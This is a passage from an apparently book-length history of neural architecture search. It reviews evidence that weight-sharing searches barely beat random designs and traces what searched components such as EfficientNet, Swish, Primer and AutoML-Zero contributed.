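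In the decisive experiment, Yu and colleagues removed weight sharing and gave the samplers of ENAS and NAO the true accuracies from the benchmark instead of the shared-weight scores. ENAS's chance of beating the best of ten random draws rose from 7 to 90 percent, and NAO's rose from 62 to 92 percent. Both strategies could therefore learn from accurate scores. Weight sharing had reduced the computation the searches needed, but the scores it produced were close to useless in this search space.

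Other researchers found similar problems. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports that shared-weight rankings correlate with the true ones but vary a lot between runs, and that the top-ranked design is unlikely to be a good one. In *Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020), researchers trained a shared network for 150 epochs, ranked 10,000 designs with it, then trained it for another tenth of an epoch and ranked them again. The two rankings had a τ of 0.547, meaning that almost a quarter of the pairs of designs had switched order after 12 more batches of data.

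Weight sharing may not always work this badly. Yu and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment at Google that found a strong correlation on CIFAR-10, using a different method of training the shared weights and a small sample of designs. Yu and colleagues' tau measurements also don't apply directly to DARTS, which never scores separate designs during its search, though its final rounding step causes a similar problem.

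### Eight methods, and the training recipe

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, widened the comparison to eight methods and five image datasets. For each combination they ran the search eight times, drew eight random designs from the method's own search space, and trained all 16 with the method's own code. They reported the relative improvement,

RI = 100 × (A_search − A_random) / A_random,

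where the two A's are average accuracies. If random designs average 90 percent and searched ones 90.9, RI is 1. The measure cancels out any advantage that a method gets from an easier search space or a better way of training.

| Dataset | DARTS | P-DARTS | StacNAS | MANAS | CNAS | ENAS | NAO | NSGANET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.44 | −0.48 |
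| CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 2.87 | −0.20 | −0.89 | −3.44 | −0.01 | 1.37 |
| Sports | −0.13 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.33 | −1.06 | 0.67 | −2.05 | 0.43 |
| Indoor scenes | 0.10 | 1.19 | 0.05 | 1.48 | −0.66 | 0.13 | −1.53 | 2.00 |
| Flowers | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0.70 | −2.48 | 0.47 | −0.13 | 1.47 |

In 13 of the 40 cases, the searched designs performed worse than the random ones. Only P-DARTS, a later variant of DARTS, beat the random designs on all five datasets. The methods looked most dependable on CIFAR-10, where seven of the eight did at least as well as random designs, but their inventors had tuned them on that dataset. Yang and colleagues noted that none of the eight papers reported how long the tuning took. A user with a new dataset would have to repeat that work or hope that the settings carry over, and for CNAS and NAO they evidently didn't.

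The largest gain from search over random designs on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points. Yang and colleagues had noticed that the accuracy of the random designs varied by more than this from one method to another, and suspected that the training recipes were the cause. They trained eight random designs from the DARTS space in several ways. The plainest recipe was 600 epochs with no extras. The most elaborate added stronger data augmentation, a form of dropout, extra outputs partway through the network to help training, more filters, and another 900 epochs. Accuracy differed by over three points between these two recipes, more than four times the best gain from any search. One of the random designs reached 98.15 percent with the full recipe, only 0.25 points below the record at the time.

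A paper that introduced both a new search method and a better training recipe could therefore set a record even if the search contributed nothing. Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues found the same effect in *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* (2019) when they retrained three networks with DARTS's recipe instead of their own simpler one.

| Network | Designer | Error, simple recipe | Error, DARTS's recipe |
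|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | People | 5.91% | 3.65% |
| A ResNeXt network | People's design space, random sampling | 4.90% | 2.75% |
| DARTS's best cell | Search | 5.21% | 2.63% |

The ResNeXt network beat DARTS's cell when trained with the simple recipe and trailed it by 0.12 points with the better one. Comparing ResNeXt's 4.90 percent error with DARTS's published 2.83 percent would have suggested that the search nearly halved the error.

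### Why random designs were so good

Most of the designs in these search spaces were good because people had built the spaces from parts that worked. Radosavovic and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research, measured how much this matters by training 100,000 networks, 25,000 from each of four design spaces. Two of the spaces contained the same blocks of convolutions and differed only in whether a skip connection, which people had invented, went around each block. More than 80 percent of the networks with skip connections had an error under 8 percent, compared with only about 15 percent of those without. Random search therefore needs two draws for a 95 percent chance of finding a network that good in the space with skip connections, and 19 in the other.

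The cell spaces had also improved over time. Radosavovic and colleagues drew about 1,000 networks from each of the spaces used for NASNet, AmoebaNet, progressive search, ENAS and DARTS, and trained them all the same way. Random networks from the two oldest spaces were clearly the worst, and those from the DARTS space were the best. By their count, the DARTS space contains 242 billion cells, about 1/300,000 as many as the NASNet space. Each team had learned from its predecessors which options to drop, so part of the progress that papers attributed to new search strategies probably came from this pruning. The ResNeXt design space, which contains only variations on a human design, was about as good as the DARTS space when networks had the same number of weights.

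In their paper on randomly wired networks, Xie and colleagues argued that comparing search strategies inside one space cannot show how much the space itself matters. They instead built new spaces with generators that drew a random graph by one of three standard methods from graph theory and turned it into a network, with data flowing along the edges and an operation at each node. Several of these generators produced networks with competitive accuracy on ImageNet without any search for a good wiring. People still chose the operation at each node, divided the network into stages and gave each stage a single input and output, so the design was far from purely random.

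Even the choice of operations mattered little in the DARTS space. When Yang and colleagues replaced the usual operations with deliberately poor ones, including plain convolutions as large as 11×11, the average accuracy of random designs fell by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the human-designed layout of the cells mattered more than the operations the search selected.

### When the differences are close to the noise

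When most designs are good, the differences between them are hard to measure. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. Accuracy averaged 97.03 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range of 96.18 to 97.56. They also trained 32 designs twice, changing only the seed. A design's accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average, and the rankings from the two runs had a Kendall's τ of just 0.48.

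These figures are enough for a rough calculation, assuming that the noise and the true differences both follow normal distributions.

1. Two measurements with the same noise differ on average by 1.13 times the noise's standard deviation. The noise in one training run is therefore about 0.13 / 1.13 = 0.115 points.
2. The spread of 0.23 points among the 214 designs includes this noise. Variances add, so the spread in true accuracy is √(0.23² − 0.115²), or about 0.20 points.
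3. Suppose design A is truly 0.10 points better than design B. The difference between one run of each has a noise of 0.115 × √2 = 0.163 points, so B gets the higher score about 27 percent of the time. Telling them apart with 95 percent confidence takes about ten runs of each.

Suppose a random search fully trains ten designs once each and keeps the best. The highest of ten normal draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should score about 97.03 + 1.54 × 0.23 = 97.38 percent. A quarter of the variance is noise, so about a quarter of the winner's lead over the mean is luck, and its true accuracy should be about 97.30 percent. DARTS's published average in the same space is 97.24 percent.

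DARTS would still use less compute, since the whole procedure takes 6.5 GPU-days and ten full trainings would take about 15. But when ten random tries perform this well, a method that learns has little room to improve on them, and a comparison based on one or two runs can't detect the difference.

Shorter training makes the ranking even less reliable. In Li and Talwalkar's rerun of DARTS on CIFAR-10, the best of four designs after 100 epochs was the worst after 600. Changing the size of the network, as DARTS does after its search, also changes the ranking. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 designs with two different numbers of cells, some moved by as many as 18 places.

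Noise matters less in spaces where the designs differ more. Radosavovic and colleagues trained a top-ranked and a middle-ranked ResNet 100 times each, from a space with widely varying depths and widths. The gap between the two networks was large compared with the variation between runs.

### Where learning did better

Zoph and colleagues had run their own comparison for NASNet in 2017. They gave reinforcement learning and random search the same amount of computation on CIFAR-10, and after 20 epochs of training the best network from reinforcement learning was over one percentage point more accurate. Its best five and best 25 networks were also more accurate on average, so the lead did not depend on one lucky design. Zoph and colleagues still called random search a difficult baseline to beat. They said the gap was smaller than in Zoph and Le's original search because NASNet's search space was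 well constructed.

That is decent evidence that the controller learned something. This search trained every candidate separately, so it avoided the problem that Yu and colleagues found in shared weights. Their experiment with true accuracies also suggests that a controller can learn under those conditions. But Zoph and colleagues measured the lead after 20 epochs, long before the networks were fully trained. They did not report how much of it remained after full training, and a network that learns quickly can rank higher at 20 epochs than it would at the end.

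A smaller test on a different task also favoured learning. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) describes a search for networks that label every pixel of an image. The researchers compared 20 designs from the trained controller with 20 random ones, and the controller's were reliably better, both in the short training used for the search and in longer training. The random designs' ranking after short training had a correlation of 0.90 with their ranking after longer training, so short training was a good guide here.

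The most thorough reply came from a Google team, in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020). The paper objected that the critics had mostly used small datasets and narrow search spaces, and that a poor result might only mean that an algorithm is hard to implement and tune. The team included Le and Hanxiao Liu, the first author of DARTS, so it had a stake in the answer. Its method, TuNAS, combined shared weights with a controller trained by REINFORCE. TuNAS searched three spaces of increasing size for accurate ImageNet networks that would run on a phone within a fixed number of milliseconds.

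| Search space | Possible designs | Random search, best of 50 | TuNAS | Existing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | 10²¹ | 74.0% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | 10²⁸ | 73.2% | 75.3% | 74.8% |
| Similar to MobileNetV3 | 10⁴³ | 73.5% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

TuNAS beat random search by one point in the smallest space and by about two in the others, although random search used two to three times as much computation. Bender and colleagues repeated each whole search five times, and the results varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. Random search still trailed on the validation data when it tried 250 designs. The larger spaces were harder because they contained fewer good networks. A single random design had an average validation accuracy of 74.1 percent in the smallest space and 71.7 percent in the largest. The smallest space also had well-chosen filter sizes, mostly taken from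 an earlier search that used more computation. When the researchers replaced them with a simple doubling rule, TuNAS's accuracy fell by 1.0 to 1.5 points.

This shows convincingly that a search with shared weights can beat random search on a practical problem, but it doesn't settle whether the controller was responsible. Bender and colleagues' random search trained each design separately for 90 epochs, with no early stopping and no shared weights, so it was much less efficient than either of Li and Talwalkar's random searches. Part of TuNAS's lead may come from using less compute to judge each candidate. Better training of the shared weights accounted for nearly half of the gains in the enlarged space. In the largest space, TuNAS only matched the existing network MobileNetV3.

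Bender and colleagues also confirmed part of what the critics had argued. They retrained MobileNet v2, the hand-made network that Le had said his team's search beat by two percent. Its accuracy rose from the published 72.0 percent to 73.3, while a searched network called MnasNet stayed at 74.5 percent when retrained the same way. Better training of the older network removed about half of MnasNet's published lead, and MnasNet was also slightly slower.

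In the same year, Xie and colleagues took a middle position in their review of weight sharing. They wrote that random search would find a good design given enough computation, but that experiments had shown it to be less efficient than the alternatives. They added that it was useful for measuring how difficult a search space is.

### What "comparable to random search" means

The phrase means that a search does not reliably return better networks than random search when both use the same search space, the same training recipe and about the same computation. How much this counts against the search depends on the random method. ASHA measured hundreds of designs and dropped the bad ones early, so a search that only equals ASHA may still work well. On Penn Treebank, though, search failed to beat a single network drawn at random without any testing, which means the computation spent on searching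 was wasted.

The searched networks in both studies were among the best of their time, and the random ones were nearly as good. The random networks still depended on expertise, since experts had chosen the parts, the layout and the training recipe before the random sampling began. The findings apply mainly to low-compute searches with shared weights in cell spaces. They are weaker evidence about the compute-heavy searches of 2016 and 2017, which trained each candidate separately.

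Random search is automatic, so these comparisons don't rule out automating network design. They are evidence against Dean's more ambitious idea that the software was learning from its results much as a human expert does. In the small cell spaces that most researchers used, such learning improved results by a few tenths of a point on images and not at all on text.

### Reproducibility, benchmarks and checklists

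Outsiders had trouble making such comparisons partly because published searches were hard to repeat. Li and Talwalkar examined 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at three leading conferences since 2018. To reproduce a result exactly, another group needs the code for the search, the code for training the final network, the random seeds, and a record of any tuning of that network. None of the 12 papers supplied everything. Five came with no code, and one came with only the training code. The other six had both kinds of code but no seeds, and two of those, ENAS and DARTS, also lacked a record of how their final networks had been tuned.

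There was also little evidence that a method usually works, because ten of the 12 papers reported only the best network from what was apparently a single search. Li and Talwalkar acknowledged that the reason was the time and expense of running more experiments. Their own had taken several months and tens of thousands of dollars.

Radosavovic and colleagues showed that comparing only the best network from each method can favor whichever method sampled more networks. They drew 100 networks from a design space as the baseline and 1,000 from the same space as the "new method". The larger set had the lower minimum error in 90 percent of trials. They proposed comparing the whole distribution of errors instead, and found that 100 to 1,000 networks per space were enough. Training 500 networks on CIFAR-10 took about 250 GPU-hours, slightly more than training one standard network on ImageNet.

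Yang and colleagues proposed that papers report how much a search method improves on the average random design. Li and Talwalkar instead suggested reporting how many times more computation random search would need to match the method's result, which would give credit to a method that reaches the same accuracy with less computation.

In 2019, Marius Lindauer and Frank Hutter published a checklist of good practice that included repeating the entire search rather than only retraining its best model. Bender and colleagues followed this advice in their experiments with TuNAS.

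NAS-Bench-101, which researchers at Google and the University of Freiburg released in 2019, reduced the computation these comparisons need. The researchers had already trained every network in the search space, so a strategy that would normally train its candidates one by one can look up their accuracies instead. Hundreds of repeated searches then take little computation, and the gap between each result and the best possible one is known. However, the problem is small and artificial, with networks that use only three operations. A search with shared weights also still has to train those weights itself, as Yu and colleagues did.

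Researchers still use random search as a baseline. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes a search that normally starts with a known design and variations on it. The paper also includes a random-search version that starts with 16 designs drawn uniformly from the search space.

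## What architecture search left behind

A search method that barely beats random search can still produce a useful network. Between 2017 and 2021, Google published several network designs produced with architecture search, and other people adopted them. Software found some parts of each design and people supplied the rest, in proportions that varied widely.

### Image networks

EfficientNet is probably the best known. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, presented eight networks, B0 to B7, but software designed only the smallest. It searched the same space as an earlier Google search, MnasNet, and scored each candidate by

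accuracy × (F / 400 million)^−0.07,

where F is the number of arithmetic operations the network needs per picture. Doubling F lowers the score by about 5 percent, so a network with twice the arithmetic has to raise accuracy from, say, 74 percent to nearly 78 to come out ahead.

People worked out how to enlarge B0, the network that the search had found. An engineer can enlarge a network by adding layers (depth), adding filters to each layer (width) or using larger input images. Tan and Le found that increasing any one of these alone did little good beyond about 80 percent accuracy on ImageNet, so they increased all three together. They multiplied depth by 1.2^φ, width by 1.1^φ and image size by 1.15^φ, with a larger φ for each larger network. The three constants came from a small grid search on B0. Computation grows with depth and with the squares of width and image size, so raising φ by one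 multiplies computation by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15², or about 1.9.

EfficientNet-B0 classified 77.1 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly, and B7, its enlarged version, classified 84.3 percent. B7 matched the record, held by an AmoebaNet that Google had enlarged to 557 million weights, 8.4 times as many as B7. The improvement from B0 to B7 came from extra computation and the rule for dividing it among the network's depth, width and input resolution. The rule also improved networks that people had designed, ResNet and the earlier MobileNets, so it would have been useful without any architecture search.

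The search produced a good starting point, EfficientNet-B0. It was 1.1 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50, the standard human design, and used less than a tenth of the arithmetic. Part of that accuracy lead came from a newer training recipe. When Ross Wightman and colleagues retrained an unchanged ResNet-50 with a modern recipe in 2021, its accuracy reached 80.4 percent. B0's efficiency advantage was real, because retraining did not reduce the arithmetic ResNet-50 needed. However, B0's main building block came from MobileNetV2, another human design.

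*Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) combines automated search and manual engineering more closely. For the larger of two phone networks, Google's team started with MnasNet's unmodified design and ran NetAdapt, a program that trims a network to suit a particular phone. Each round, NetAdapt generates many slightly smaller versions, trains each briefly, and keeps the one that loses the least accuracy per millisecond saved.

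The engineers then found slow layers at both ends of the network, outside the search space. Near the end, one layer did the same calculation at 49 positions in the picture before another step averaged the positions. They moved the layer to after the averaging so that it ran only once, which also let them delete some neighbouring layers. This saved 7 milliseconds with almost no loss of accuracy. Halving the number of filters in the first layer saved 2 more. The finished network matched MnasNet's 75.2 percent accuracy and took 51 milliseconds per picture on a Google Pixel phone, compared with MnasNet's 71. If the savings add up, these two manual changes account for nearly half of the improvement.

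### An activation function and a way to alter pictures

Between layers, a network passes each number through a simple activation function. The usual choice was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. In 2017 a Google team that included Zoph and Le searched through combinations of elementary functions and recommended one they called Swish:

swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x).

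Two other groups had already published this function, so the search rediscovered it and made it better known.

Swish is now part of many language models, but mostly inside a larger component that people designed. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested Swish and dozens of other changes to the Transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, using one codebase and a network of about 223 million weights. Some of the versions they tested add a gate, which multiplies the activation function's output by a second set of numbers calculated from the same input. The table gives the loss on unseen text (the logarithm of perplexity), where lower is better.

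| Activation function | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.838 | 1.803 |
| GELU, designed by people | 1.838 | 1.792 |
| Swish | 1.847 | 1.789 |

Without a gate, Swish had a slightly higher loss than ReLU, though it did better on three of four later tasks. Adding a gate to ReLU lowered the loss by 0.035, and replacing ReLU with Swish in the gated version lowered it by only 0.014 more. The human-designed GELU, also with a gate, did almost as well as Swish. In shorter runs that Narang and colleagues repeated five times, the standard deviations for these two gated versions were 0.003 and 0.006, so the final gap of 0.003 between them is too small to show that either is better.

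Gated Swish, or SwiGLU, later became standard in Meta's Llama models and in many others that copied them. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used it in its baseline and found that gated GELU performed equally well. The search therefore produced a component that works, but developers would have lost very little without it.

AutoAugment, another Google project, searched for a training method instead of an architecture. Engineers routinely rotate, shear or recolour training pictures so that a network trains on more varied examples. In 2018 AutoAugment used a controller to search about 10³² possible policies, each specifying which alterations to apply, how often and how strongly. The learned policy raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.3 to 77.6 percent, a larger gain than most architecture searches had achieved over random designs.

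A year later, several of the same researchers replaced AutoAugment with RandAugment, which picks alterations at random from a list of 14. A small grid search is enough to tune its two settings, the number of alterations applied to each picture and their strength. RandAugment matched AutoAugment's 77.6 percent accuracy with ResNet-50, and with EfficientNet-B7 it reached 85.0 percent, compared with AutoAugment's 84.4. AutoAugment had learned its policy on a proxy task, with a small network and part of the data, but larger networks and datasets turned out to need stronger alterations. The lasting discovery was that strong, varied alterations help, even without the elaborate policy that the controller had learned.

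### The Evolved Transformer and Primer

A Transformer uses an operation called attention, which compares each word in a text with the others and mixes in information from the most relevant ones. Google ran two large searches for better versions of the Transformer.

The first search, in 2018, began with copies of the Transformer and evolved them on translation. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) reported in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that the resulting Evolved Transformer matched the original's quality and was about 1.3 times faster. The speed-up depends on the chip. In their 2021 paper, Patterson and colleagues reported that on Google's TPU v2 chips the Evolved Transformer trained in 0.62 days and the original in 0.81, but on Nvidia P100s the times were 3.2 and 3.5 days, a speed-up of only 1.1.

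Training the chatbot Meena emitted 96.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the design was credited with saving another 48.5 tonnes. Those figures imply that an ordinary Transformer would have needed about 1.5 times as much energy, a larger advantage than the 1.3-fold one from translation. With the 1.3-fold advantage, the saving would be about 29 tonnes, which is still nine times the 3.2 tonnes emitted by the search itself.

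The search recovered the energy it used almost entirely because that one model was so large. Each training run of the translation model on TPU v2 chips saved about 10 kilowatt-hours, and the search had used 7,500, so developers would have had to train it about 750 times to recover the energy. The 2022 paper's claim that a search recovers its energy if people train the resulting model "more than a few times" is therefore true only of large models.

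All these savings depend on the Evolved Transformer keeping its advantage on other tasks, and Narang and colleagues found little evidence that it does. In their tests it had a higher final loss than the ordinary Transformer (1.863 against 1.838) and completed 12 percent fewer training steps per second. The two were level on English-to-German translation. The Evolved Transformer did better on a set of language-understanding tasks but much worse on summarizing news articles, where it scored 10.8 against 17.8.

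Most of the other modifications, nearly all designed by people, did no better. Those that helped were usually small changes, made the network bigger or slower, or came from people working in the same codebase. Narang and colleagues had kept the hyperparameters fixed, which could have handicapped some designs, as unequal tuning had handicapped the LSTM in earlier comparisons. They argued that a useful change should not depend on finely tuned hyperparameters. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, and it never caught up. To check for programming errors, they wrote to the inventors of 12 modifications, and the six who answered all confirmed that the code was right. They concluded that improvements to the Transformer often fail to carry over to other code and tasks.

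The second search produced a network called Primer. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) reported that the network reached the quality of T5, an established Google language model, with 4.2 times less computation. The paper also compared it with a strengthened T5 that used better normalization and gated Swish. The table gives the hours of TPU v3 time that each network needed to reach two levels of perplexity.

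| Network, about 537 million weights | Hours to reach 13.25 | Hours to reach 12.69 |
|---|---|---|
| Original T5 design | 15,700 | not reached |
| Strengthened T5 | 4,600 | 16,500 |
| Primer | 3,800 | 8,300 |

The known improvements already cut the computation by a factor of 3.4. Primer reduced it by a further factor of 1.2 at the first level and 2.0 at the second. So and colleagues acknowledged that training the baseline for too long can inflate such ratios, because a network close to its limit improves very slowly. They used T5's published training schedule to avoid choosing a flattering one. The overall factor of 4.2 is therefore a fair comparison with the model Google had published, but a factor of 1.2 to 2 is a better estimate of what the search added to existing knowledge.

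Two changes produced most of Primer's gain. One squares the output of ReLU. The other adds a small convolution inside the attention step, so that each word's numbers also depend on those of the two words before it. David So and colleagues had to find these among many changes that had no effect or made results worse. For example, the evolved program multiplied some values by −1.12, which had no effect, and shared weights between two parts of the attention step, which generally made results worse. They recommended a version with only the two main changes, which developers could add to an ordinary Transformer in a few lines of code.

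Squared ReLU has had some use since then, for example in NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 language models. Zhao and colleagues, at Tencent, tested 19 modifications, including squared ReLU, by adding them one at a time to a model with 1.2 billion weights. Squared ReLU raised the average score on 12 tests by half a percentage point, or 2.4 times the standard deviation between repeated baseline runs. This suggests a real improvement, but when 19 modifications are tested, a few will look this good by luck, and squared ReLU did not pass the stricter threshold that accounts for this. Only two of the 19 did, and one of those repeatedly failed to train at 3 billion weights. People had designed most of the modifications that failed, so a poor success rate is not specific to automatic search.

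### Why the Transformer came from elsewhere

Researchers at Google published the Transformer in June 2017, less than four weeks after Pichai introduced AutoML. The company's architecture searches could not have found it, even with a better search strategy, because none of their search spaces included a network that directly compares all the words of a text. Zoph and Le's search for a language network covered only formulas that combine the newest word with a memory of the earlier ones, and the image searches covered arrangements of convolutions and pooling layers.

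A wider search space is harder to search. Primer's search combined basic mathematical operations, from which a program can build attention, but 78 percent of random programs as long as the Transformer broke down within five minutes of training. In small trials, searches that started from random programs found nothing useful. So and colleagues therefore filled the starting population with copies of the Transformer. The search could then improve on the Transformer, but it relied on a design that people had already invented. The trials were short, however, and a far larger search from random programs might have done better.

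Other advances of the period came from outside architecture design. Language models improved greatly because developers made them larger and pretrained them, training each model on a huge body of general text before adapting it to particular tasks. An architecture search holds the data and training task fixed and gives every candidate a small budget, so it can't show the benefit of training on a thousand times more text.

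Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure which algorithmic changes mattered. They expressed each change as a compute-equivalent gain, where a gain of 10 means the new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and Transformers, measured how each improved with more computation, and extrapolated the trends to the scale used in 2023.

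| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

The gains multiply to a total of about 3,360, so each share is a fraction of that total's logarithm. The second row refers to a 2022 DeepMind finding, known as Chinchilla, that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. The last row includes activation functions, normalization and similar parts, and most of those that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a gain of less than twofold. Architecture searches were mostly choosing between changes of this kind.

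The exact numbers are unreliable. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and a small error in a trend's slope becomes a large one when the trend is extended so far. The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, perhaps because of better data or many small, untested improvements. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. The ranking is more reliable, because the top two rows still made up most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent.

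Their work also suggests a weakness in searching with proxy tasks. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from about 8 times in the smallest comparison to an estimated 77 times at the scale of 2017. Some changes may make small models worse and large ones better, and a search that tests candidates on small models would discard them. Such a search would still have detected the Transformer's eightfold advantage, but only if the search space had included the Transformer.

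### Searched designs in 2025 and 2026

Architecture search still has industrial uses, mainly where a company already has a good network and wants it to run faster on particular hardware. NVIDIA's Puzzle, published in 2024, starts with a trained language model and, for each layer, trains substitutes that imitate the original but need less computation. It measures how much each substitute lowers quality and how much time it saves, then solves for the best combination that fits a given chip. NVIDIA used it to shrink Meta's Llama 3.1 from 70 billion weights to 51 billion, and reported that the smaller model handled 2.17 times as much text per second and kept 98.4 percent of the original's accuracy.

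NVIDIA's Jet-Nemotron models of 2025 began with a trained model. Full attention becomes very slow on long texts, so the search identified the few layers where it was needed and replaced it in the rest with a kind of attention that takes less computation. NVIDIA reported that the models generated text up to 53.6 times as fast as comparable models. Much of that speedup comes from the replacement, and people designed the version used in the final models.

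Neither project has to train thousands of networks from scratch, because the candidates inherit most of their weights from a model that already works. The goal is also easy to measure. An engineer has little intuition for which of a model's 80 layers could be removed when it runs on a particular chip, but software can time every layer on that chip.

Phones and small devices suit search for the same reason, and Google used it again for MobileNetV4 in 2024. Networks found by older searches are also still in use. *Hybrid Deep Learning for Traceability and Classification of Industrial Slate Tiles* (2026) describes a system that sorts roofing tiles with MobileNetV3-Small, seven years after Google released it. The system's developers used the network with weights pretrained on ImageNet and did not run their own search.

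AutoML became an ordinary tool for data in tables, such as sales records. Amazon's free AutoGluon needs only a few lines of code, and its developers reported in 2020 that after four hours of training it had beaten 99 percent of the human entrants in two public data science contests. It does this mostly by training a list of standard models with sensible default settings and combining their predictions. It helps non-experts, as Auto-WEKA's developers had hoped to do, but it does little searching and produces no new architectures.

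Google absorbed Cloud AutoML into a broader service, Vertex AI, in 2021. In September 2024 it stopped letting customers train new AutoML models to classify text and directed them to Gemini, its general language model. A business could now classify text by describing the categories in a written instruction, a task that had once required labelled examples and a day of training.

### Pichai's forecast

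Pichai had allowed five years, until May 2022, for network design to reach ordinary developers. By then many developers were using neural networks, but few were designing them. Instead they adapted published networks, as Thomas had recommended. EfficientNet spread this way. By 2021, Patterson and colleagues had counted more than 4,000 copies of its code and that of a related object-detection network on the code-sharing site GitHub. One search had served thousands of projects, which was an efficient use of computing but the opposite of designing a new network for every user. After 2022 many developers stopped training networks altogether and sent requests to a large language model that somebody else had built.

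Machine learning experts did not become less valuable. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. This was a rival's account of offers to a few people, and demand for researchers can rise even when software takes over part of their work, because each researcher then gets more done. But the offers are hard to reconcile with Dean's suggestion that a hundred times more computation might replace machine learning expertise. By 2025 the leading companies had increased their computation by far more than that and were paying experts more than ever.

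## From searching designs to searching programs

The architecture searches all depended on search spaces that people had filled with proven parts. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) at Google tried to do without most of that help. They searched for whole learning algorithms, starting from empty programs and using only basic mathematics. The search used the same kind of evolution as AmoebaNet, which Real had also led.

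### Programs that start empty

An AutoML-Zero program works on a small memory that holds single numbers, lists and tables of numbers. Each instruction reads from the memory, applies one operation and writes the result back. AutoML-Zero allowed 65 operations, roughly the mathematics that schools teach before calculus. None of them computed derivatives, so a program that learned by following a slope had to include its own instructions for calculating the slope.

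Every program has three functions, called Setup, Predict and Learn. The software tests a program in five steps:

1. Set the whole memory to zero and run Setup once.
2. Put the numbers for one training example into the memory, run Predict, and read the prediction from a fixed place.
3. Add the correct label to the memory and run Learn, which may change anything stored there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other training examples.
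5. Run Predict alone on the validation examples and score the predictions.

All three functions start with no instructions. In each round, as in the AmoebaNet search, the software copies a good program and changes the copy at random. It inserts or removes one instruction, rewrites a function with random instructions, or alters one detail, such as a constant or where a result is stored. Most of these changes do nothing useful, so the search has to be fast. It went through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second on each processor core, partly because the tasks were tiny and partly because it recognised duplicates from their first 20 predictions.

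Random search rarely found good programs, whereas in the cell spaces a single random draw had often been nearly as good as a search. For the simplest task, fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in ten million did better than a standard hand-written method, even though the team had fixed the programs' length and allowed only the necessary operations. Evolution found good programs five times as often. Its advantage grew on harder tasks, and random search found no good programs once the relationship was no longer a straight line.

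In one experiment, the team generated data with a small neural network that had random weights. When the search used only one such dataset, the best program contained the right weights as constants. With 100 datasets, each generated with different weights, memorizing the weights no longer worked, and the search produced a program that learned them by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients in a neural network. The team had limited the search to the operations a two-layer network needs.

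For the main test, the team restored nearly the full list and used pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, so a program only had to tell frogs from trucks, for example. The software compressed each picture from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. In 13 of 20 searches, the winning program did better on new pairs of classes than a hand-designed two-layer network. On full-size pictures, the best program classified 84.1 percent correctly, compared with 82.2 percent for the two-layer network and 77.7 percent for a simple linear method. The comparison was fair to those two methods because the team spent as much computation tuning them as it did finding and tuning the evolved program. But convolutional networks had been far better at CIFAR-10 for years, and the search space had no practical way to express a convolution.

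The winning program added noise to its input, multiplied parts of the input together, scaled every gradient to the same length, and used the sum of all its past weights to make predictions. People had already published versions of each technique. The single search that rediscovered them ran 10,000 processes for five days, equivalent to about 137 years on one core.

Real and colleagues also gave good evidence that such tricks were more than luck. Eight of 30 searches with only 80 training examples produced a program that added noise inside the network, a known defence against memorizing. None of 30 searches with 800 examples did. When training had to finish quickly, all 30 searches produced a learning rate that fell over time, compared with three of 30 when it could take longer. These searches started with the working neural network to save time.

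People still had to interpret the results. An evolved program might set its learning rate to the product of two unrelated quantities because that value happened to work well on the search tasks. It would work badly on another task, so a person had to find the line and replace the product with a constant that could be tuned. The team called this work time-consuming.

### Lion

Three years later, a Google team that again included Real and Le searched for only the optimizer, the part of a learning algorithm that turns slopes into changes to the weights. The search, described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023), started from a population of copies of AdamW rather than from empty programs. AdamW is a version of Adam and the usual choice for large models. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent slopes and one of their squares,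 and divides the first by the square root of the second.

The search could add, delete or change lines of code using 45 mathematical functions. It scored each optimizer on a training job that took at most 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU v2 chips, and the whole project used about 3,000 TPU-days. Chen and colleagues compared the evolutionary search with a random search and a search that could change only AdamW's constants, giving each of these four times as much computation. Evolution clearly beat both over five runs. In a separate test, the best of two million random programs was much worse than AdamW.

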